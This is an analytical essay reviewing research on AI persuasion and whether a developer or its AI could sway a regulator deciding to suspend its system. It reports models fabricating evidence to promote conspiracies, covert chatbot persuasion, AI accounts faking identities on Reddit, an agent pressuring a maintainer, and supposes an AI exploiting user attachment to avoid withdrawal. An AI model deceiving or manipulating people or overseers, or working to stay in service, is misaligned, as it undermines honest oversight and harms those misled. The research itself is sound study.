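The *Science* study checked nearly half a million AI claims and found that the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, the LSE reports. When researchers told GPT-4o to argue from facts, its accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to 60, according to Science News. AISI cautions that this doesn't mean false claims are more persuasive than true ones, since a model that needs many facts may just run out of reliable ones and continue with worse.

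False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Participants also reported learning as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue for or against it. Standard GPT-4o, with permission to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it, so the truth had no clear advantage. Participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted the conspiracy.

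This changed when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.6 points, but still lowered belief about as much as before. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts.

The remaining 4.6 points matter for the commission because they came from a model whose claims were mostly true. Costello and colleagues describe how it could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine true statements to imply something false. The developer's brief, which made sixty true claims and left out one trial, worked the same way, and checking every sentence would not have exposed the omission.

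Whether a model will mislead people depends on how its developer has built it. In the last of the four experiments, the researchers gave newer models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies, and belief in them fell by 14 points even when the model's task was to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and about 41 per cent of its claims for the conspiracies were false. For both Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share was over 80 per cent. Truthfulness training can therefore protect an audience, but in the commission's case it would have to come from the company whose product is under review.

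Correction worked well in these experiments. After a second conversation, in which an AI told participants they had been misled and rebutted the false claims, belief was lower than at the start. But this correction came immediately, from an AI that could identify what to correct. A misled commissioner might receive no correction for months, or receive one only from a rival with an interest in the outcome.

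Costello and colleagues also examined which people AI persuades most easily. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade, but age and political views made no reliable difference. Education by itself would therefore give officials little protection. The result for frequent users suggests that familiarity with AI could make officials more sceptical of it as well as more dependent on it.

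### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion doesn't always change what they do, such as how a commissioner votes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested action in their fourth experiment. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Most of the difference came from donors giving larger amounts.

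Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a more political request in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about signing real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and voting reform. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on the petition's website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 percentage points in the second.

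The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose among all the methods raised it by 23.7.

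These correlations compare methods of persuasion, not individuals, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed, or that people act without regard to what they believe. They are also imprecise, because with 15 data points a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies differed so little in the signatures they produced that any link with opinions would have been hard to detect.

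A further analysis helps to explain the pattern: opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already had. The developer needs the votes of two members who lean towards suspension, so it would have to change their opinions, which makes the opinion experiments the better guide to its chances. A commissioner also has to vote for or against suspension, whereas someone who agrees with a petition can leave without signing. Getting sympathetic staff or outside experts to speak up for the developer would be more like collecting signatures, which AI seems to do effectively with almost any method.

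Some evidence suggests that people are more careful in public. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post and say how likely they would be to share it. Conversations promoting conspiracies raised participants' private belief but had little effect on what they would post. After conversations that argued against a conspiracy, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by about 24 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people fear sharing something false would damage their reputation. A commissioner who must give reasons for a vote has a similar fear, but publicly calling a system safe enough to keep running is much more respectable than endorsing most conspiracy theories, so concern for reputation would offer less protection.

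### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in which 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen by about 85 per cent, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, so its influence had not faded faster than that of people. In a new donation test after four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect.

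Other researchers have found that much of the persuasive effect fades early. Rand told AFP that about half of it remained after a month in the British experiments and about a third in the American ones.

How much this fading matters for an oversight body depends on when it votes. A chat with a commissioner in January would probably contribute little to a vote in October, but a chat the evening before would have nearly its full effect, and the vote would stand even if she later returned to her old opinion. An AI persuader would therefore need good timing or continued access more than lasting changes of mind. With continued access, the effects of each conversation might also add up, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

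### Conditions missing from the experiments

These results show that, in text conversations between strangers, AI has reached the second grade on the scale of skill set out earlier, which is beating expert persuaders in a matched conversation. They don't show that it has reached the third, because none of the models had to plan a campaign over months and across many people. Waldron reports that the most persuasive model in the *Science* study moved opponents by 25 points, which is a very large effect for one conversation but far short of the fourth grade, moving almost anyone to almost any view. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion "on paper" but denies that this carries over to the real world.

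Several conditions that matter for the commission were missing from the experiments described here:

- officials as the audience;
- high stakes, for the person deciding or for others;
- spoken or face-to-face conversation;
- a persuader whom the audience already knows and trusts;
- repeated conversations about the same decision;
- an opponent who can answer the AI in front of the same audience.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text. This suggests that people may gain little from speaking, even though competitive debaters train that way and a lobbyist can read a commissioner's face. An existing relationship could matter more, since Hackenburg and colleagues also note that text messages can be unusually effective when they come from friends.

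Higher stakes could make people harder or easier for AI to persuade. People usually think more carefully about a decision that could lead to deaths or end their career, and they have more reason to check what they hear. But people who think more carefully also want more information, which AI supplied effectively in the experiments.

Live opposition would be the biggest difference between the experiments and a real suspension hearing. In the experiments, the AI was alone with the participant, so nobody else could point out an omission or ask where a number came from. At a hearing, the commission's lawyers, patients' groups and rival companies would answer the developer's case. The conspiracy experiments show how much a correction can undo, though the corrections were also given without opposition and came last. In a real case, the commissioner's own AI assistant could speak last, after the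 hearing has closed and the other side can no longer reply.

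## Whether AI can move the public outside experiments

The developer in the commission's case could try to persuade the public instead of the commissioners. The legislature that wrote the commission's statute can rewrite it, and legislators need votes. If enough voters saw a suspension as a threat to their hospitals, the legislature might narrow the commission's powers or fill its vacant seats with people friendlier to the developer.

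To use this indirect route, the developer has to get people's attention, hold them in conversation, shift their view, keep it shifted until it matters, and turn it into pressure on a decision. In most of the experiments, researchers took care of the first two steps by paying people to chat. Outside the experiments, the losses at each step multiply. If one person in 100 replies to a message, one in 25 of those changes their mind, and a third of those still hold the new view on polling day, it takes 7,500 messages to produce one lasting change.

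### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 used AI models to canvass voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a campaign supplies speeches and press releases for the model to draw on, and the model then texts voters, who can reply. One vendor's system also scores each voter's support from 0 to 100, so the campaign knows whom to contact again.

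Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trained its models in deep canvassing, a technique built on long, sympathetic listening. Marty Santalucia, a partner, said the firm had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, about one for every 86 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7 per cent) had a conversation with the model.

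These figures are for conversations, not changed votes, but the American election experiment allows a rough conversion. About one participant in 25 switched their stated vote, and at that rate 35,000 conversations would produce at most 1,400 switches. Each switch moves a vote from one candidate to the other, so 1,400 in a single race could overturn a lead of just under 2,800. If 300,000 people voted in that race, the lead would be a little under one percentage point. But Vector's conversations served more than one campaign. Spread evenly over 20 races, they would produce 70 switches in each, which would matter only where the lead was below 140 votes. Parsi's 400 conversations would produce 16 switches, in a state that CBS News calls "ruby-red".

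Even this estimate is probably too high. Some people who answer a campaign's texts already support it, and some of the conversations may have been meant only to find out what voters cared about. David Rand, who helped run the experiment, warned in AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that voting intentions "aren't the same as actual votes". If the number of switchers also fell by two-thirds in a month, as the American effect did, only about 470 of the 1,400 voters who switched after conversations in early October would still be switched by election day.

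The estimate could be too low if people talk to chatbots for longer outside the experiment, where the typical conversation took about six minutes. Santalucia said that 10 to 20 per cent of people who replied stayed in the conversation for at least an hour, though an hour of texting can consist of a few short replies with long gaps between them. He described a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the model about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never shared with anyone. Her story suggests that a chatbot can win someone's confidence quickly, but it doesn't show that she changed her vote.

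### The price of a changed vote

Claims that AI makes persuasion cheap often leave out the cost of finding someone to persuade. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to include it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later.

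They then paid for real advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. If 5 conversations in 100 produce a lasting change, each persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered that cost to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48. The estimate for YouTube advertisements was $100.

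The chatbot's advantage depends on different assumptions about how much of each method's effect would survive outside the survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. They justified this partly by citing Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact in general elections has minimal persuasive effects. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would remain. The table applies their arithmetic to other assumptions.

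| Share of the survey effect that survives | YouTube advertisement, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
| 14 per cent | $7 | $343 to $529 |
| 100 per cent | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison is between the advertisement's $100 in the top row and the chatbot's $48 to $74 in the bottom row. Assuming that the same share of the effect survives for both would underrate the chatbot, because its price already includes finding someone willing to talk, while a YouTube viewer may be looking away from the screen. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people they recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the survey participants did. If half the chatbot's effect survived, its cost would rise to $96 to $148, and it would lose most or all of its advantage.

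The number of people who can be recruited to chat with an AI is a bigger constraint than price. Chen and colleagues estimate that getting every American on Prolific to chat would yield about 5,500 votes, and that showing their Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000, or one for every 2,300 adults. In a state with 2 per cent of those adults, that would be about 1,100 votes. Better models could increase the number of votes per conversation, but they wouldn't by themselves make more people answer an advertisement.

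### Simon on attention

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, is doubtful in large part because people are hard to reach. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is hard, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. His earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, adds that political messages compete for very little spare attention and that people are generally sceptical of them. He also expects people to discount AI systems they dislike or distrust, as they already do with politicians and news media.

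The best reply is that many people now go to chatbots by choice. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* cites a Pew Research Center survey from October 2026 in which 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for election information during that year's campaign. That is roughly 21 million people, or about 600 for each of Vector's conversations. The article also describes a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly, in which 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate. After users shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. The participants knew they were in a study and used chatbots more than most people, so 36 per cent is too high an estimate for voters in general.

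How readily a chatbot gives such advice seems to depend on the conversation. Researchers at Princeton had 160 people put a fixed set of questions to their own ChatGPT accounts before the election. ChatGPT named a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026). When the researchers repeated the exercise after the vote, it named one in 34 of 616. The Yale participants could keep talking and explain themselves, which may be why they got recommendations much more often.

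A campaign has to buy attention that the company behind a popular chatbot already has. Outsiders can also reach some of the chatbot's users by changing the material it draws on. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a Denver-area transit board race that chatbots could barely identify. One candidate got profiles for himself and his opponents onto Ballotpedia, an election information site, to give chatbots information about the race. His aim was harmless, but the case suggests that a few pages can shape a chatbot's answers to voters about an obscure office, and many oversight bodies are obscure.

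A field experiment published after the midterms bears directly on whether a company could turn this attention into influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

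This experiment is the best evidence so far against the fear that a slightly biased assistant will gradually change its users' politics. Chen, Kalla and their colleagues had expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them, but eight weeks of ordinary use did little to make the covert version more persuasive. The experiment also supports Simon, since Kalla concludes that chatbots cannot force people into the kind of conversation that persuades them.

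The result is less reassuring about people who raise the subject themselves. Most users probably have little reason to discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version may have had few chances to argue. A commissioner preparing for a hearing would ask about the case every day. The effect of the open conversation also suggests that a company could instead run an honest assistant for years, then have it argue openly just before a vote. Users would notice, and so would researchers like those at Princeton, who needed only 160 volunteers to audit ChatGPT's answers. But a company facing a suspension might accept the criticism if the vote went its way.

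### Tadepalli on the missing evidence

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuaders, their effects should be visible somewhere. He looked at elections and social media and found almost no sign of them.

His main example is AI-generated advertising. Campaigns and their allies spent over $187 million on it in the midterms, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. A programmer in Dallas remembered only that the AI advertisements he saw had seemed obviously fake.

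This is weak evidence about the ability that the experiments measured, because viewers couldn't question the AI-made pictures or hear an answer to their objections. A Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 AI advertisements would be as good as any in the past. Even then, they would only match ordinary advertisements, which have small effects.

Tadepalli also argues from the polls. If AI messages had changed many minds, he says, the side that used them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But Vector, the firm with 35,000 AI conversations, worked for Democrats, so the same reasoning would credit AI texting with the polling error, which 1,400 votes could not have caused. Polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point error can hide a one-point campaign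 effect in either direction. The election results are therefore evidence against an enormous effect from AI advertising, but they don't show whether there was a small one.

The evidence from foreign influence operations is stronger because we can see the operations themselves failing. Tadepalli notes that in OpenAI's first report on groups that had used its models for covert propaganda, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. CNA reports that, before the midterms, the research firm Graphika found that three China-linked networks on X got most of their attention from their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations never reach a large audience, although they can do more if influencers or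 politicians share their content.

Investigators can only count the operations they find, and the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned CNA that some attempts may not have come to light. A successful operation would presumably be harder to spot than one whose accounts only reply to each other. These are reasons to treat the record with caution, but they are not evidence that hidden successes exist.

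One striking exception to Tadepalli's pattern comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, reports that the accounts, which used GPT-4o, ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI paid contractors to rate its arguments. The two tests measured different things, and as Chen and colleagues point out, people's ratings of how persuasive a message seems are a poor guide to whether it changes minds.

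The accounts also lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, so some of their success may have come from invented experience. Linch thinks this makes the study a more realistic guide to malicious use. That seems right for anonymous forums, but a developer appearing before a commission under its own name couldn't invent an identity.

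Despite this result, Linch places current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and attracting an audience. That is compatible with AI beating debaters and canvassers in matched conversations. ChangeMyView users had asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to attract an audience, which is where campaigns and propagandists lose almost everyone. It wouldn't have to attract one at an oversight body either, because members have a duty to hear the parties. Tadepalli's evidence is therefore strong evidence against AI capturing these bodies by persuading the public, but much weaker evidence against it persuading officials directly.

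### Turning opinion into pressure

Changing votes is also an imprecise way to influence a regulator. Someone who switches candidates after a conversation about hospitals hasn't told the winner what to do about the commission, and the winner may have campaigned on other things. The developer would do better to find people who already sympathise with it and get them to make a specific demand.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran petition experiments with paid participants. If people who answer campaign texts signed as readily, which is optimistic, 35,000 conversations would bring in about 4,500 to 6,900 extra signatures, mostly from people who already agreed. That is at least three times the number of switched votes, and every signature would be about the decision the developer cares about. The scores that texting systems assign to voters would help the developer find people likely to sign.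 Legislators may still ignore a petition if they suspect that an interested company organised it.

Public pressure in support of the commission could also weaken. Simon thinks careless use of AI by governments and the media could damage democracy more than attempts to swing elections, because it could erode trust in institutions. Ahmed told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented. If the public doubted everything it heard about AI incidents, the developer could escape pressure without convincing anyone that its system was safe. Election results wouldn't show such a loss of trust, so the quiet midterms aren't evidence against it.

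### Attachment and the return of GPT-4o

People may also defend an AI system because they are attached to it. In August 2025 OpenAI restored GPT-4o, a model it had withdrawn from ChatGPT, after users protested. These users were already attached to the model from using it, so nobody had to win their attention or change their opinion of it. Any fading of the attachment also mattered less, because each conversation could renew it while the model was available.

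The protests show that a loyal minority can reverse a decision about an AI system when its members care intensely and most other people don't care much. A commission that suspended a popular system could face a similar reaction, probably within hours. The developer could tell its users what the commission had done and where to complain, with no need to invent support. Legislators would then hear from people with sincere grievances, who are harder to dismiss than fake accounts.

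But the protesters were OpenAI's customers, and the company could give them what they wanted without breaking a law or overriding a finding that the model was dangerous. A commission has to apply a statute and doesn't lose revenue when users leave. Its members would also hear from people harmed by the system, who had no comparable role in the dispute over which models ChatGPT should offer. The episode shows that users' attachment to a model can sway a company with commercial reasons to listen, but not whether it could sway a regulator that is legally required to act.

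As far as is known, GPT-4o did not plan the August 2025 protests or cultivate users' loyalty in order to stay in service. A model with no aims of its own can become hard to withdraw just because its developer trained it to be pleasant company. A system that did aim to keep running could exploit the same attachment, and the resulting protests might look exactly the same to an outside observer.

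## Officials and legislators as targets

The developer could directly persuade the people who will vote on the suspension. Premise 3 assumes that officials are as persuadable as survey participants. No published experiment seems to have tested this by having an AI system try to change serving officials' minds about a decision they faced. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which human advocates, voters and researchers approached legislators and mayors.

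### Changing a belief and changing a vote

Unlike a survey participant, an official who changes her mind still has to vote, and her party, her constituents and her career can all give her reasons to vote against her new belief. A legislator may decide that the developer's system is safe and still vote for tighter rules because her voters are afraid of it. She may also vote the developer's way while privately thinking the system is dangerous, so a persuader can win her vote without changing her mind about the system.

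Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 recorded votes by state legislators, on 33 laws in 10 American states, with opinion in their districts. The legislators voted with their district 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if they had voted at random. Their own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did. Matsusaka found no reliable link between voting with the district and competitive elections, media attention or party pressure.

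If legislators vote mostly according to their own views, a persuader who changes those views should be able to change some votes. But a legislator's ideology develops over years and is often why voters chose them, so one conversation is unlikely to shift it. Persuasion is more likely to work on questions that ideology doesn't settle, which may include whether a particular AI system is safe enough to keep running.

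Commissioners don't face voters, but they can be pressured through their careers. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, as Caputo (2026) recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. If the nine-member commission were an American federal agency of that kind, the president could now dismiss a member over a vote to suspend. This could work against the developer, since a member it had convinced might still fear a president who wanted the suspension. If the president sided with the developer, however, it might not need to persuade the commissioners at all.

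### How officials judge evidence

Experiments on politicians' reasoning give little support to the idea that hearing advocacy for a living makes officials harder to fool than other people. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors as other people. They were more inclined to stick with a failing course after investing in it and to favour whichever option the researchers described as the status quo.

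These habits could push the commission either way. The system is already running, so a preference for the status quo would work against suspension and help the developer. But members who have spent months building a case against the system may be slow to change course.

AI's main advantage over human persuaders was the number of facts it put into a conversation. In another experiment, *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about public services. The politicians tended to read it in line with their existing attitudes, and this tendency grew when they received more evidence. If commissioners react the same way, more facts might harden a hostile member's opposition. But the Danish politicians interpreted the information on their own, whereas an AI system would answer a member's objections one at a time.

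Policymakers also seem to misjudge how much a study proves. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found that policymakers gave more weight to good news about a programme than to bad news, and too little weight to how uncertain the results were. Brazilian mayors did somewhat better in experiments across 2,150 municipalities, which Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reported in *How Research Affects Policy*. The mayors would pay to learn the results of research, changed their beliefs when they heard them, and valued studies with larger samples more. However, they did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

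The developer could easily exploit that last habit without saying anything false. Its brief mentions two foreign regulators that let the system run. If those countries use it only for booking appointments, their decisions are weak evidence about using it in hospitals, but a commissioner who thinks like the mayors might give them full weight.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues told mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the chance that a municipality would use such letters by 10 percentage points, so information alone can change what officials do as well as what they believe. But the conditions were very favourable, because the policy was simple, effective and likely to bring in money, and probably few people in town hall had a reason to oppose it. Officials deciding whether to suspend a widely used AI system would face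 organised opposition whichever choice they made.

### Briefings from lobbyists

Lobbyists who tried to win support for pending bills did much worse. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. The lobbyists gave technical information about bills they cared about to legislators the researchers had chosen at random.

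The first experiment took place in the lower house of a southern state and covered 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who was well known in the building met legislators in their offices and briefed each one on four bills. A staff member of the legislature's own veterans' caucus gave the same briefings to other legislators. The researchers then recorded which legislators cosponsored the bills, or publicly signed on as supporters. In the other three experiments, held in a northern state, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent legislators information about education funding, and the researchers counted supportive tweets.

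The table shows how often legislators publicly supported a measure. The last column adjusts for differences between the groups and gives a 95 per cent margin of error, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Who gave the briefing | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (± 4.1) |
| Legislative staff member, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (± 6.1) |
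| College lobbyist, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (± 2.7) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (± 3.3) |
| Trade association president, 2018 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect, and the first three experiments involving them make a gain of more than about three points unlikely. Some legislators may still have been convinced, because few tweet about a budget line even when they support it. In the 2016 and 2017 experiments, the lobbyist asked every legislator for a tweet, and only the research sheet differed between the groups.

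Camp and colleagues conclude that the information worked when it came from the staff member, and that legislators trust their own staff more than an outside advocate. Their evidence is weaker than it looks from the raw figures. By chance, the staff member's briefings more often covered two bills that were popular anyway, and once the researchers allowed for this, the gain fell from more than 10 points to 4, which is within the margin of error. The gap between the staff member and the advocate could also be due to chance. An earlier experiment with the same staff member found a gain of about 5 points, which makes the conclusion more believable.

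Two other experiments they describe suggest something similar. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. In the other, lobbyists raised legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points by taking their staff to dinner, but lobbying staff in the capitol building had no such effect. The difference suggests that the setting and the relationship matter a good deal, and an AI system can't meet staff in person over a meal.

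These results are weaker evidence against AI persuasion if the lobbyists failed because they lacked something AI would have. In three of the four experiments, legislators received only a short document by email or post, whereas AI gained its lead in long, fast exchanges. But the veterans' advocate met legislators face to face, on an issue where nobody else was lobbying, also without success. If they discounted his arguments because he was an advocate, they would probably discount a developer's AI system for the same reason, however well it argued.

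### Messages from voters

The largest effects on legislators' votes came from people who offered hardly any argument. In New Hampshire, the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's supporters e-mailed only one group (50CAN, *Experiments in Advocacy*, 2023). Legislators in that group received about three e-mails each and were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the policy, according to the essay *Writing Your Representatives*.

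In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) tested the effect of constituents' phone calls on Michigan legislators. A charity phoned residents about a bill against bullying in schools, then offered to connect them to their legislator's office for free. The calls raised legislators' support for the bill by about 12 points. The researchers arranged for legislators to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls, and 50CAN reports that more calls had no greater effect.

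These figures are probably too high. With 120 legislators split into two equal groups and a close vote, the margin of error on a simple comparison would be about 18 points, so only a very large estimate would have been distinguishable from chance. The Michigan study had only 148 legislators. *Writing Your Representatives* also stresses that each experiment covered a single bill in a single state.

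Still, a likely explanation for the contrast with the lobbyists is that a legislator learns from a constituent's call that people who can vote her out care about the bill, even if she learns little about bullying. Butler and Nickerson tested the effect of this kind of information more directly in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008, then gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents.

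This fits with Matsusaka's finding that constituents' opinion usually comes second, because on most bills a legislator may not know what her district thinks. A persuader could therefore get further by changing her beliefs about her voters than her beliefs about AI. It might show her a poll with a loaded question, or send her letters from invented constituents.

AI has been able to write such letters for years. In a 2020 experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent more than 7,000 state legislators e-mails written by either people or GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT (*The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, 2023). Legislators replied to GPT-3's e-mails only about two percentage points less often. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, since current models write much better. It also measured replies, and legislators can reply politely without committing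 to anything.

Letters may also stop persuading legislators once they are cheap to produce. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that ten thousand e-mails now cost about as much to produce as a hundred, and that duplicates and form letters have already forced legislators' offices to find new ways of interpreting their mail. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so she may get no more than three e-mails about a bill. Members of the US Congress were each getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. If AI brings every legislature to that level or beyond, offices will probably rely more on visits and on people they know. The developer and the patients' groups that oppose it would then both lose a cheap way to influence legislators.

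Letters from the public have less force with the commission than with the legislature that controls its powers and budget, because commission members don't face re-election.

### Who gets a meeting

A persuader also has to reach the official. Staff in legislators' offices decide who gets a meeting, and money appears to influence them. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group e-mailed 191 congressional offices, all from one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen of its members who lived nearby. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this to only a third of the offices, chosen at random. It described the visitors to the other offices as concerned constituents.

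Mentioning the donations had little effect on whether the group got a meeting, which happened in 48 per cent of offices that knew about the donations and 43 per cent of the others. But it made senior people much more likely to attend. A member of Congress or chief of staff met the group in 12.5 per cent of the offices that knew and 2.4 per cent of those that didn't. The e-mail did not claim that anyone had given money to the politician whose office received it.

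Kalla and Broockman say their field experiment tells us little about votes. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never answered the e-mail. An older laboratory study disagrees with the experiment about money. 50CAN reports that when 69 congressional staff drew up mock schedules, they favoured constituents but gave no advantage to people linked to political action committees, which raise money for campaigns. Staff may have behaved better in a laboratory than they would at work, so the field experiment is the better guide to what offices do.

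Both versions of the e-mail were otherwise identical, so more skilful wording would not have got CREDO's members a meeting with more senior people. An AI system acting for itself would have nothing comparable to offer, at least openly, while one working for a rich company could rely on the company's donations and contacts. Gatekeepers can also refuse a persuader that lies about who it is. In tests by the UK's AISI in July 2026, an agent using false identities pressed a real software maintainer, who refused.

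Access is less of an obstacle in a formal case, where the commission has to hear the developer regardless of what the commissioners' staff think. But a commissioner can decline private conversations, and in many proceedings the rules forbid them or require a record of them.

### Doing an ally's work

Hall and Deardorff (2006) offer an explanation for why companies keep paying lobbyists even though lobbyists fail to change minds. Most theories, they observe, treat lobbying either as an exchange, in which a group gives something for a vote, or as persuasion. Both assume the lobbyist wants to change a legislator's preferences. Hall and Deardorff propose treating lobbying as a subsidy instead.

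A legislator cares about more issues than her office has time to work on. A lobbyist who shares her aim on one of them supplies free research, political intelligence and drafting. This help lets her do more on that issue without doing less on the others, and it doesn't change her opinions. On this account, it makes sense for lobbyists to focus on allies, because an opponent has no use for help with something she doesn't want to do.

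Suppose a legislator already thinks the commission has too much power. A bill to limit it would take her office 200 hours of legal research, drafting and counting votes, and she can spare 10 hours a week. The bill would take 20 weeks, by which time the session may be over. If the developer does 150 of those hours for her, the bill takes five weeks. An experiment that measured her opinion of the commission before and after this help would find no effect, because her opinion didn't change.

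The subsidy theory also helps to explain the null results above. It predicts that lobbyists will go to their allies, but the lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' study briefed legislators picked at random. Camp and colleagues note that their lobbyists also stepped in late, when the bills were largely written, and that lobbying may matter more at the drafting stage or with a few key gatekeepers.

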